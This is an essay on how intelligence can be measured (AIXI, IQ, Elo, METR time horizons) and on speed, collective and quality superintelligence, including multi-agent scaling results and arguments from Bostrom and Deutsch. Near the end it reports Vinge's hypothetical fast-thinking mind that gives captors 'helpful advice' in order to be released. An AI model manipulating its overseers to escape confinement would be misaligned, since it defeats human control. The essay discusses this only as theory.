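A measure can rule this out by counting the length of the program as well as its success. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of its description. A stored multiplication table with 10,000 entries takes about 70,000 bits and scores roughly 0.0002, and bigger tables score even lower. A multiplication procedure, however, can handle ever larger numbers without getting longer. But Choi's measure is always relative to a domain such as arithmetic or chess, so it doesn't put all minds in one order either.

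No computer can run AIXI. Finding *K* for a given world would require checking whether any shorter program also describes it, but some programs run for ever and there is no general way to tell which. Even if *K* were known, there would be far too many possible sequences of actions to plan over. Two possible actions per turn give more than a million sequences over 20 turns, before counting the ways the world might respond. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computing power to make steady gains.

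The score is uncomputable for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to turn the score into a practical test, but such a test can only sample the environments.

AIXI also depends on its reference machine, sometimes disastrously. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", there is a possible world that seems normal while the agent obeys the rule but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. If the reference machine gives this world enough weight, AIXI obeys the rule. It then never gets evidence against the punishing world, because that world and a normal one predict the same experiences as long as AIXI obeys. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior".

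Suppose AIXI has to guess a sequence of bits. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it will stick to a rule that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. When the score is based on an ordinary machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score.

This problem largely doesn't affect pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, explains that changing the machine adds only a fixed number of wrong guesses when the task is just to predict a computable sequence. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent never learns what the actions it didn't take would have led to.

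The natural remedy is to exclude contrived reference machines like the ones in these proofs, but nobody has found a good test of which machines are reasonable. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some ordinary computer can imitate each other with short interpreters. This excludes fewer machines than we would like, because a dogmatic machine may need only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The proposal also requires choosing an ordinary computer first, so the ranking still depends on a choice of machine.

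Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory". That is fair mathematically, but the score is still informative when one agent beats another on every machine that anyone would seriously propose. However, "seriously propose" has no definition, and the choice of machine probably matters most when comparing good agents with similar scores.

### An agent inside its own world

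AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses are the computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains AIXI. The theory treats the agent and the world as two separate machines that pass messages to each other. A contest against AIXI is also missing from the environments in *E*, so the score never tests an agent against the strongest possible opponent.

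The theory needs a list of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of the agents who use it, because adding the missing hypotheses one at a time doesn't work. Suppose two ideal agents play each other, and someone adds the first player's strategy to the second player's list. The second player now has different expectations, so its best strategy changes, and the first player's list may not contain the new one. Adding it to that list changes the first player's best strategy in turn, and so on without end.

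*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a list. It replaces the environment with a "universe", a single program that produces both what the agent perceives and what it does, so the agent has to predict its own actions along with everything else. It then widens the list of universes just enough to include agents of this kind, by giving the programs access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can.

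In one version, based on earlier work, the oracle reports whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above a certain threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. In their own version, the oracle answers questions about the agent's predictions of what comes next. They proved that a consistent set of answers exists, which stops the regress.

The older oracle may give arbitrary answers about programs that never finish. The new one doesn't, but all the agents that use it must start from the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both oracles are uncomputable, so the extension doesn't help anyone build a machine that could run. It also keeps a simplicity prior, which still depends on the choice of reference machine.

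The extension changes which behaviour counts as best. In the "twin prisoner's dilemma", two identical copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the rest of the world defects, while an embedded agent cooperates because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about which choice is rational, and which agent ranks highest on the scale now depends on the answer.

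### Is the average over all worlds the right target?

Even with an agreed reference machine, the average might measure the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an AI has to be useful in this world, so its performance over all computable worlds isn't what matters. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered in 2007 whether people would score very well, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. If a modest learning program ranked above a great physicist, most people would conclude that the scale didn't measure intelligence.

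One could restrict the score to tasks that people care about now or might care about in future. Genewein and colleagues reply that a strict cut-off would introduce strong assumptions and invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. A less strict method is to give familiar kinds of world more weight, which amounts to choosing a reference machine on which they have short programs. The score's dependence on the machine is then useful, because one can adjust the weights by changing the machine. But the score then measures intelligence for a particular kind of world, and people who care about different things will choose different weights.

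The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to weighting environments by simplicity. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the real one. People also disagree greatly about what "simple" means, and nature combines simplicity with complexity, as when a few kinds of particle make up a galaxy.

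Part of this objection has an answer. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, and the weights of infinitely many environments can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero. So any set of weights must eventually favour shorter programs over longer ones. But this doesn't settle which of two environments with programs of moderate length should get more weight, or justify halving the weight with each extra bit, so the economists seem to be right on those points.

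Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, which first discards any option if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Usually many options remain, and there is no uniquely best way to choose among them. Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that when the options are agents and the possible states include all computable worlds, the first step discards none of them. With a narrower set of tasks, it may discard many.

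### IQ, Elo and time horizons

Practical scales measure something much narrower than the Legg-Hutter score. They give usable numbers, but the numbers mean less than they appear to.

An IQ score is a person's rank among people of the same age, converted to a point on a bell curve. Psychologists set the curve's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the average, a level reached by about one person in 76 billion, so the chance that anyone alive today has one is roughly one in ten. No test can measure an IQ of 200, because testers would need an enormous sample of people to establish what performance corresponds to that score.

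An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, a score expected in about one person in 10^784. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so the score refers to a rank in a population that could never exist. A machine might answer every question on a test faster and better than anyone has, but its IQ could show only that it is above the range the test measures.

Ratios of IQ scores mean nothing either. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not 40% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, because psychologists could just as well have set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. The same two people would then score 767 and 500, a difference of 53%. For the same reason, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. If everyone became much better at reasoning, a newly standardised test would still give an average of 100.

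Chess has a better scale, the Elo rating, which predicts players' results against each other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, "strength". The ratio of two players' strengths is the odds of one beating the other. Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year. The same improvement is linear on the Elo scale and exponential on the strength scale, where the program improves by a third each year.

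Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the example to separate two problems. People disagree about what intelligence is, and so about how to rank AI systems. But even if they agreed on the ranking, they would still have to decide how to assign numbers to it, a problem far fewer writers notice. The same progress can speed up on one reasonable scale and slow down on another, so a claim that AI is or isn't improving exponentially is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

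A widely used measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. Ord compares it to the engineer's "mean time between failures". Suppose a system makes fatal errors at random, on average once every *T* hours. Its chance of completing a one-hour task is then e^(−1/*T*), which is about 90% when *T* is 10 hours, 99% when it is 100 and 99.9% when it is 1,000. As *T* goes to infinity, the chance of success approaches 100%.

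An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, for the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power than the first. In practice, METR's scale covers only a limited range, because its longest tasks take humans 16 hours. In some theories, a measure of AI ability goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord's example is relevant to them because whether that is absurd depends on the measure.

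### Many dimensions and no single order

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He objected to charts like Bostrom's, which put small animals at one end of a line and geniuses further along, as if intelligence could be measured on a single scale like loudness. Kelly compared this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, which is wrong because every living species has been evolving for equally long.

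Kelly wrote that if there were a single line, it should be possible to put an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel in the right order along it. Nobody has evidence for such an order. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are modest. Kelly thinks each mind is a combination of many kinds of thinking, and expects machines to produce new combinations that are different from human minds, not "above" them.

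He is right that there is no single natural order, and the problem with the Legg-Hutter score supports him. When minds have many abilities, their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, and no natural fact determines those weights. But this doesn't mean that no two minds can be compared. An Olympic decathlete is a better all-round athlete than a typical ten-year-old under any scoring rule a sports federation would consider, because the decathlete is better at all ten events.

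One mind can often be ranked above another even if it is worse at a few things. Suppose minds X and Y are scored from 0 to 1 on 100 equally broad abilities. If X leads by 0.5 on 99 of them and trails by 0.5 on the last, Y ranks higher overall only if that last ability carries more than half of the total weight. For example, someone who cared almost only about finding acorns could rank a squirrel above a person.

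Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, accept Kelly's premise that intelligence isn't a single number. But in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that this is also true of animal intelligence, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between machines and humans. The example overstates the ability of the individual human brain a little, since people went to the Moon with the help of centuries of shared knowledge. Still, it shows that one kind of mind can be far ahead of another even if no single number measures the gap.

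Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only comparing minds field by field, because it calls for a large lead in virtually every field of interest. Kelly predicts that engineers will never be able to build a single machine that does everything better than people do, but that prediction makes sense only if "better at everything" has a meaning.

Kelly's second claim is harder to defend. He wrote that there was no evidence of intelligence increasing exponentially, and that AIs were not getting "twice as smart" every three years or even every ten. But in the same passage he reported that the experts he asked had no metric for intelligence, and without one nobody can say whether AI's intelligence doubled.

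### What "twice as intelligent" can mean

One thing can be twice another only on a scale with a true zero, such as length or weight. IQ and Elo don't have one. The Legg-Hutter score does, since zero means no reward at all, but every agent scores below 1 because there is a computable world where the agent gets no reward whatever it does. No agent can therefore be twice as intelligent as one that scores 0.6. Leike and Hutter mention that it is natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. With those weights, no agent, including AIXI, is twice as intelligent as one that acts at random.

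The phrase does make sense for particular quantities on particular tasks. A chess program can be called twice as strong as another if its odds against any given opponent are twice as good, a difference of about 120 Elo points. One system can also finish the same work in half the time, or learn a game from half as many examples.

The same improvement can look large or small depending on how it is measured. When a system goes from getting 98% of its tasks right to 99%, its score rises by about 1%, but it makes half as many mistakes and completes about twice as many tasks between failures, on average. A company that has to check every answer by hand would barely notice the change. For a company that runs chains of a hundred steps and needs every step to be right, the chance of success rises from 13% to 37%.

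## What do greater speed and greater numbers add?

The simplest way for a machine to exceed people is to do the same work in less time, which is also one of the few measurable meanings of "twice as intelligent". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing intellect. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, which raises the separate question of whether some thoughts are beyond people. One system can combine these forms, as a large group of fast machines would.

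### Fast parts and fast thought

Bostrom's case for speed begins with hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer chip runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while optical cables carry them roughly two million times as fast, at a large fraction of the speed of light. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, so a machine could have parts in two cities some 200 kilometres apart that exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

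None of this means a computer thinks ten million times as fast as a person, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs each time it fires, and billions of neurons work at once. Recognising a face takes about half a second, time for only about 100 firings in a row, but a huge number of neurons take part in each step. A computer needs a great many separate operations to do the equivalent work.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it uses 100 billion connection strengths to produce each token, it needs about 200 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each connection. A 2-gigahertz processor that did one operation per cycle would take 100 seconds to produce a token. Models answer quickly only because their chips do many thousands of operations in the same cycle. Speed of thought therefore depends much more on how many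 operations a thought needs, and how many of them the machine can do at once, than on the clock rate.

A machine can also be much faster at one activity than at another. Today's models can read several books in seconds, according to Genewein and colleagues. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for a book of 100,000 words, so even at ten seconds a book, the model reads 2,400 times as fast. Its speed advantage in writing is far smaller, because each token depends on the tokens before it.

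### Running a mind 1,000 times faster

Suppose a human-level mind ran 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could do as much thinking in one second as a person does in 17 minutes, and as much in one day as a person does in 2.7 years. It could finish the work of a four-year doctorate in 35 hours. Greater speed could also give it a wider range of skills than any person has time to acquire, because it could spend the equivalent of ten years studying a subject in under four days and then move on to the next.

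Everything outside the mind would seem very slow. If a person paused for ten seconds before answering a question, the wait would feel like nearly three hours. A message takes about 0.17 seconds to go from London to Sydney and back by cable, which would be almost three minutes of the mind's time, so the mind would do better to work with other fast minds close by. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions two partial remedies, a very small body or life in a virtual world.

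Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for a slow process. A research project might take an ordinary scientist 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for cells to grow. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about two hours but still wait 10 days for the cells, so it would complete the project only 9.9 times as fast. A mind a million times as fast as the scientist would save only another two hours. The faster mind might use its spare time to devise an experiment with less waiting, if the cells' biology allows one.

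### Copies that share what they learn

Digital minds can multiply in ways people can't, though people can also form larger groups. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. Some make each mind faster or more capable, and others mainly help build a group.

| Advantage | What it makes possible | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in and producing information at high bandwidth | Speed |
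| Internal processing speed | Doing more steps each second, or more at the same time | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | A more capable individual |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, or spreading across several | Speed and numbers |
| Lossless replication | Copying a mind with its memories, and pausing or restoring it | Numbers |
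| Sharing of experience | Replaying or pooling what different copies have learned | Numbers |

The most striking difference between AI and human workers is that an AI can be copied. A model with a trillion connection strengths, stored at one byte each, can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds, while educating another human expert takes over twenty years. The copy also includes what the original remembers, so if an agent has spent a week getting to know a company's software, the company can start a thousand copies that know it equally well. The company doesn't have to train each copy, but it must still pay for the computers to run them.

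Copies can also pool their learning. During training, each copy practises on different examples and works out how its connection strengths should change to improve its answers. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one benefits from practice it never did. But developers today normally fix a model's connection strengths before releasing it, so copies in use mostly share text instead. Genewein and colleagues also note that a record of another agent's experience may not be enough for learning how to make decisions, because it doesn't always show what caused what.

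High bandwidth might change how a group is organised. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day and has to rely on layers of managers. An AI chief executive could talk to nearly every employee. With fewer layers, messages would be less distorted as they passed up and down, although employees might still have to wait for one another.

### Amdahl's law

Waiting for one another sets a limit on what numbers can do. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed this out for processors in 1967, and the same reasoning applies to minds. Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time. Let *p* be the fraction of the job that workers can share out and do simultaneously. The rest, 1 − *p*, consists of steps that must follow one another. With *n* workers, the shared part takes *p*/*n* and the sequential part takes as long as before:

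time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

As *n* grows, *p*/*n* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If 95% of the job can be done in parallel, the limit is 1/0.05, or 20. Ten workers finish 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 workers 16.8 times and 10,000 workers 19.96 times. The limit exists because a job that takes one worker 20 days includes one day of work that can't be divided among workers.

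The formula can overstate the gain from adding workers because it leaves out the time and effort they spend communicating. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while 10,000 workers form about 50 million. The formula can also understate the gain because it assumes the job stays the same size. A larger group can often take on a larger job in the same time, such as searching for a drug among a million chemicals instead of a thousand.

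Greater speed shortens the sequential steps as well. If the job consists entirely of thinking, one mind that is 1,000 times as fast finishes it 1,000 times sooner, while a billion ordinary minds finish it at most 20 times sooner. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can, at least as well. It answers the objection that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches by saying that a single fast system could use varied approaches at different times. That seems right in principle, though a mind has to notice that its first approach is bad before it will try another, and a colleague who disagrees may notice sooner.

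### Companies, science and the World chess team

Existing companies and scientific communities cannot be collective superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, because they are among the intellects that a collective superintelligence must far outperform. Comparing them with one person is more useful. Some manufacturers routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do.

Organisations are still poor at some things that an individual finds easy, such as reacting quickly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who steals chewing gum from a shop owned by the American retailer Target. An employee may stop the thief within seconds, but that is one person reacting. The company as a whole contributed its procedures and incentives, which may have taken months to work out. A company also struggles with any insight that requires combining several distant facts, because the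 facts are in different people's heads and somebody has to think of asking for them.

People dispute whether science gets much smarter as it grows. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported counting significant advances in four published lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about the same factor. If so, the extra scientists barely increased the number of significant advances.

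The count is weak evidence, since a list of the greatest advances has limited room, no matter how many great advances there were. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, thought the early discoveries were easier. The first experiments needed a flake of graphene and a few wires, while later ones needed several perfectly clean layers in exact positions. This commenter also asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. It very probably wouldn't, so the extra scientists must be adding something, even if each adds much less than Newton did.

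A chess game played in 1999 is a human example of a task that was hard to share. Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had 24 hours for each move. Its members discussed the position on an online forum, read recommendations from four young experts and then voted. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

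The World played far better than its average member could have. Different people could examine different moves, and players shared the best analysis on the forum, much of it by Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four experts. But voters can only choose among moves that somebody has already thought of, and someone still had to judge the resulting positions, so having fifty thousand players helped much more with searching for moves than with judging positions.

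### What happens when developers add agents

Since 2025, researchers have been able to run such comparisons under controlled conditions, with language models instead of people. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, using nine models and four kinds of team, including one with a coordinator and one in which every agent could message every other. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total amount of computing, so a team could outperform a single agent only by dividing the work well.

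| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer work | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The average over everything was a loss of 0.3%, but the effect depended on the task. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting in Minecraft is a short chain of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team instead had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent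 could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that rate on more of today's tasks, but people will also give them harder ones. The experiment used only 20 tasks each for software faults and command-line work, so small differences in those two areas mean little.

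A wider comparison, *PACE* (2026), combines results from many experiments and finds the same small average disadvantage for teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams scored 0.03 below a single agent that made one attempt, and 0.05 below baselines that sampled several answers. With equal amounts of thinking, the gap was 0.01. The exceptions were tasks that could be split into parts and cases where a tight limit cut off each agent's reasoning. With 100 tokens of thinking, teams scored 0.08 higher than a single agent, but from 500 tokens upwards the single agent did slightly better.

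Working in sequence can improve results in competitive programming. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares a model that repeatedly checked and improved one solution with a model that wrote up to 16 separate solutions and picked the best. With 160,000 tokens, repeated improvement scored about 0.49 and separate attempts about 0.45, but the separate attempts took less time because they ran at the same time. The best results came from combining the two methods, with several attempts that each went through 16 rounds of improvement.

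Dividing a task among agents that work in parallel can also take less computation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes a model that does five independent subtasks in a row. During the fifth, it uses extra computation because it is still processing the record of the first four, which it doesn't need. Five separate agents avoid this because each one processes only the record of its own subtask.

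Identical agents have a further weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if any two voters' errors have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent voters that *n* of them are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

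With a correlation of 0.2 between agents, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this in a small trial before building a large team. Its scaling law has a parameter that is near zero when the team has a hard ceiling and positive when extra agents still add independent evidence. Using different models or organising the team differently may reduce the correlation.

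Communication causes losses too. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li (2026) added copies of one model and found that the best number depended on the type of task. Beyond that number, results got worse mainly because of the effort of coordination, and only partly because the agents had more text to read.

The controlled experiments mostly test whether a team makes better use of a fixed budget, which may not matter to someone in a hurry. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises an analysis by Ord of "swarms", or large groups of agents. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used only half as many as the single agent did, so in theory the swarm could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that *N* agents achieve as much as one agent using *N*^λ times as many tokens as each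 of them, where λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ten agents therefore achieve as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. This formula has no ceiling, but with every tenfold increase in agents, the swarm falls further behind a single agent given the same total number of tokens.

Future groups may do better than these results suggest, because researchers designed most of the teams by hand and used models with little or no training in teamwork. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to take a long time to learn how to organise agents, much as they did with companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because AI systems have learned to organise the work themselves. Better organisation would reduce the effort spent on coordination and avoid pointless divisions of labour like the one in Minecraft, but some steps would still have to be done one after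 another.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The most impressive achievement of a swarm so far is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. It settled whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff launched groups of agents on several famous problems at once and gave different groups different versions of each. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows never break down, and others that they can. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used its coding tool to pass the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished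 about 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model took 17 more hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have run for 880,000 hours in total, or about 100 agent-years. The actual total was lower because some joined later. The agents on the earlier problem ran for about 5,000 hours in total, or seven months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computation cost several million dollars, which suggests at least a few dollars per agent-hour.

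The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens during the Navier–Stokes work. Over 880,000 agent-hours, each agent averaged about 41 tokens, or some 30 words, a second, which is roughly twelve times as fast as a person talks. They also sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens. The agents apparently worked for long stretches between messages, which is desirable if coordination takes a lot of effort.

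A swarm achieves less in a hundred agent-years than one agent does in a hundred years. If Ord's estimate held up to 10,000 agents, which nobody has shown, the swarm would match one agent given 81 to 625 times the tokens of each swarm member. A single agent would then have needed between ten months and six years. OpenAI got the answer in under four days, so using many agents saved time but took much more computation.

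It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to numbers. OpenAI was using a new model, significantly more capable than any it had released, and replaced it with a better-trained version during the work. Nobody ran the same model alone for several years, or 10,000 copies of an older one, for comparison. The search for an approach is easy to divide, because each group can try a different idea. A proof is also much easier to check than to find. Few large tasks have both advantages. When a swarm of agents at the coding company Cursor built a web browser earlier in 2026, the result "fell far short of polished software", Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

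The agents also drew on human work. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. According to Scientific American, the dispute over credit concerns a similar method that Buckmaster was using with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

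### Could each form build the others?

Bostrom argued that the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can already do well, but have the same "indirect reach". Any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others, and so do whatever the others can do.

The easiest conversion is from speed to numbers. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a person can do the work of 1,000 people by working on each one's task in turn, if it has enough memory to keep the tasks apart. If it is software, it can also copy itself. To turn numbers into speed, a group of minds has to engineer faster computers, but human companies have done this for decades, and physics permits computers much faster than today's.

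Getting from either form to quality is less certain, because someone has to discover how to build a better mind. Speed and numbers alone are clearly not enough. A million chimpanzees, or one chimpanzee running a million times as fast, would not design a human brain. Bostrom's claim therefore requires the starting minds to be above some threshold, presumably the ability to do science and keep improving on earlier results. People seem to be above it, since they already build machines that outdo them in particular fields. Evolution also produced human brains from much simpler ones by trial and error, without understanding, so a long search can find better minds. It is harder to say whether a search by human-level minds would get much further.

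The words "in time" also matter a great deal. Suppose that designing a better mind would take one human-level researcher 100 years of pure thought, and that 95% of the work can be done in parallel. A mind 1,000 times as fast could finish in 37 days. A collective of human-level minds would need at least five years, however many members it had, because the other 5% must be done in sequence. If after one year the collective learned how to build faster minds, it could give them the rest of the work and finish much sooner. Both forms might eventually gain the same abilities, but the one that started with more speed could gain them years earlier.

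## Could a mind think thoughts that humans never could?

Running a mind faster or copying it doesn't change how it thinks, but a quality superintelligence would think better than people do. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, a short summary of Bostrom's definition, describes such a mind as "qualitatively much more intelligent" but doesn't define "qualitatively". According to *Superintelligence 5*, it could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, and it wouldn't have to be better than people at the work they can do.

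Adding a long list of numbers shows, on a small scale, the difference between speed and quality. Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 at one a second needs eleven and a half days. Someone else may notice that 1 and 1,000,000 make 1,000,001, that 2 and 999,999 make the same, and that there are 500,000 such pairs. That person gets the answer, 500,000,500,000, in about a minute. The first person would have to add about 17,000 times as fast to match that, and would have to start again for a list of a different length.

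Anyone can learn the pairing trick once they see it. It is much harder to say whether there are ideas that people could never understand, however long they thought and however good their teacher was.

### Dogs, missing abilities and "strong superhumanity"

Bostrom argues by analogy with other animals, which couldn't do some of the things people do even if they had unlimited time. Writers who believe human understanding has permanent limits often make the same comparison. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who disagrees with them, cites their example that a dog will never understand prime numbers. If a dog's brain has such limits, a human brain may too, and a better mind might not.

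He also points to people who lack one specific ability. Some people with good hearing and normal intelligence can't recognise a familiar tune (congenital amusia), and others can't recognise faces. General intelligence doesn't make up for the lack, because these abilities depend on specialised brain circuits. If everyone had amusia, nobody would know that an ability was missing. From such cases, Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human has, which a machine could have with no more computing power than a brain. It might, for example, see the structure of a table with a thousand columns as immediately as people see a face.

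These analogies make quality superintelligence plausible but don't settle how much it could do that people can't. Someone who can't recognise faces can often identify friends by their voice, walk or hair. So a mind that lacks an ability may still reach the same result, only more slowly. Still, Bostrom thinks better mental architecture and learning methods may matter even more than processing power and memory, though they are harder to predict. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he speculates that philosophy has progressed so slowly because the human cortex is unsuited to it.

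The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a similar contrast two decades earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Such a mind could still be dangerous, because a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to the prisoner's release. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, though he allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the mind first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and admitted he couldn't say precisely what the strong kind would be like.

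### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, thinks that people are not in the dog's position. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, rejects the worry that artificial minds might be to humans as humans are to insects. His reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer, meaning one with a sufficient set of basic operations, can imitate the computations of any other computer if it has enough time and memory.
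3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. A human brain can therefore carry out any computation that an artificial mind can, unless it runs out of time or memory.
5. Technology can make up for a shortage of either, because people can use the same hardware as the artificial mind.
6. Humans can therefore think anything that an artificial mind can.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch described this as the hardware half of his argument. The other half is about explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch believes that all new understanding comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses, so every thinking being must create understanding in basically the same way. He calls people "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation.

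The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch said that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something else, he argued, then Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which amounts to belief in the supernatural.

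That reply overlooks the possibility that some things have explanations that other minds can follow and humans can't. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, for example, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees can't create explanations at all, while humans can create any explanation. But he allows that universality could have several levels, and only tentatively assumes that people reached them all in one jump.

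Some philosophers deny the first step of the hardware half, that thinking is computation, but most people who expect a computer to become superintelligent have to accept it. The third step is only approximately true, since no brain has unlimited memory. One critic in the forum discussion adds that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it with a different program, so some of its built-in structure may limit what it can think.

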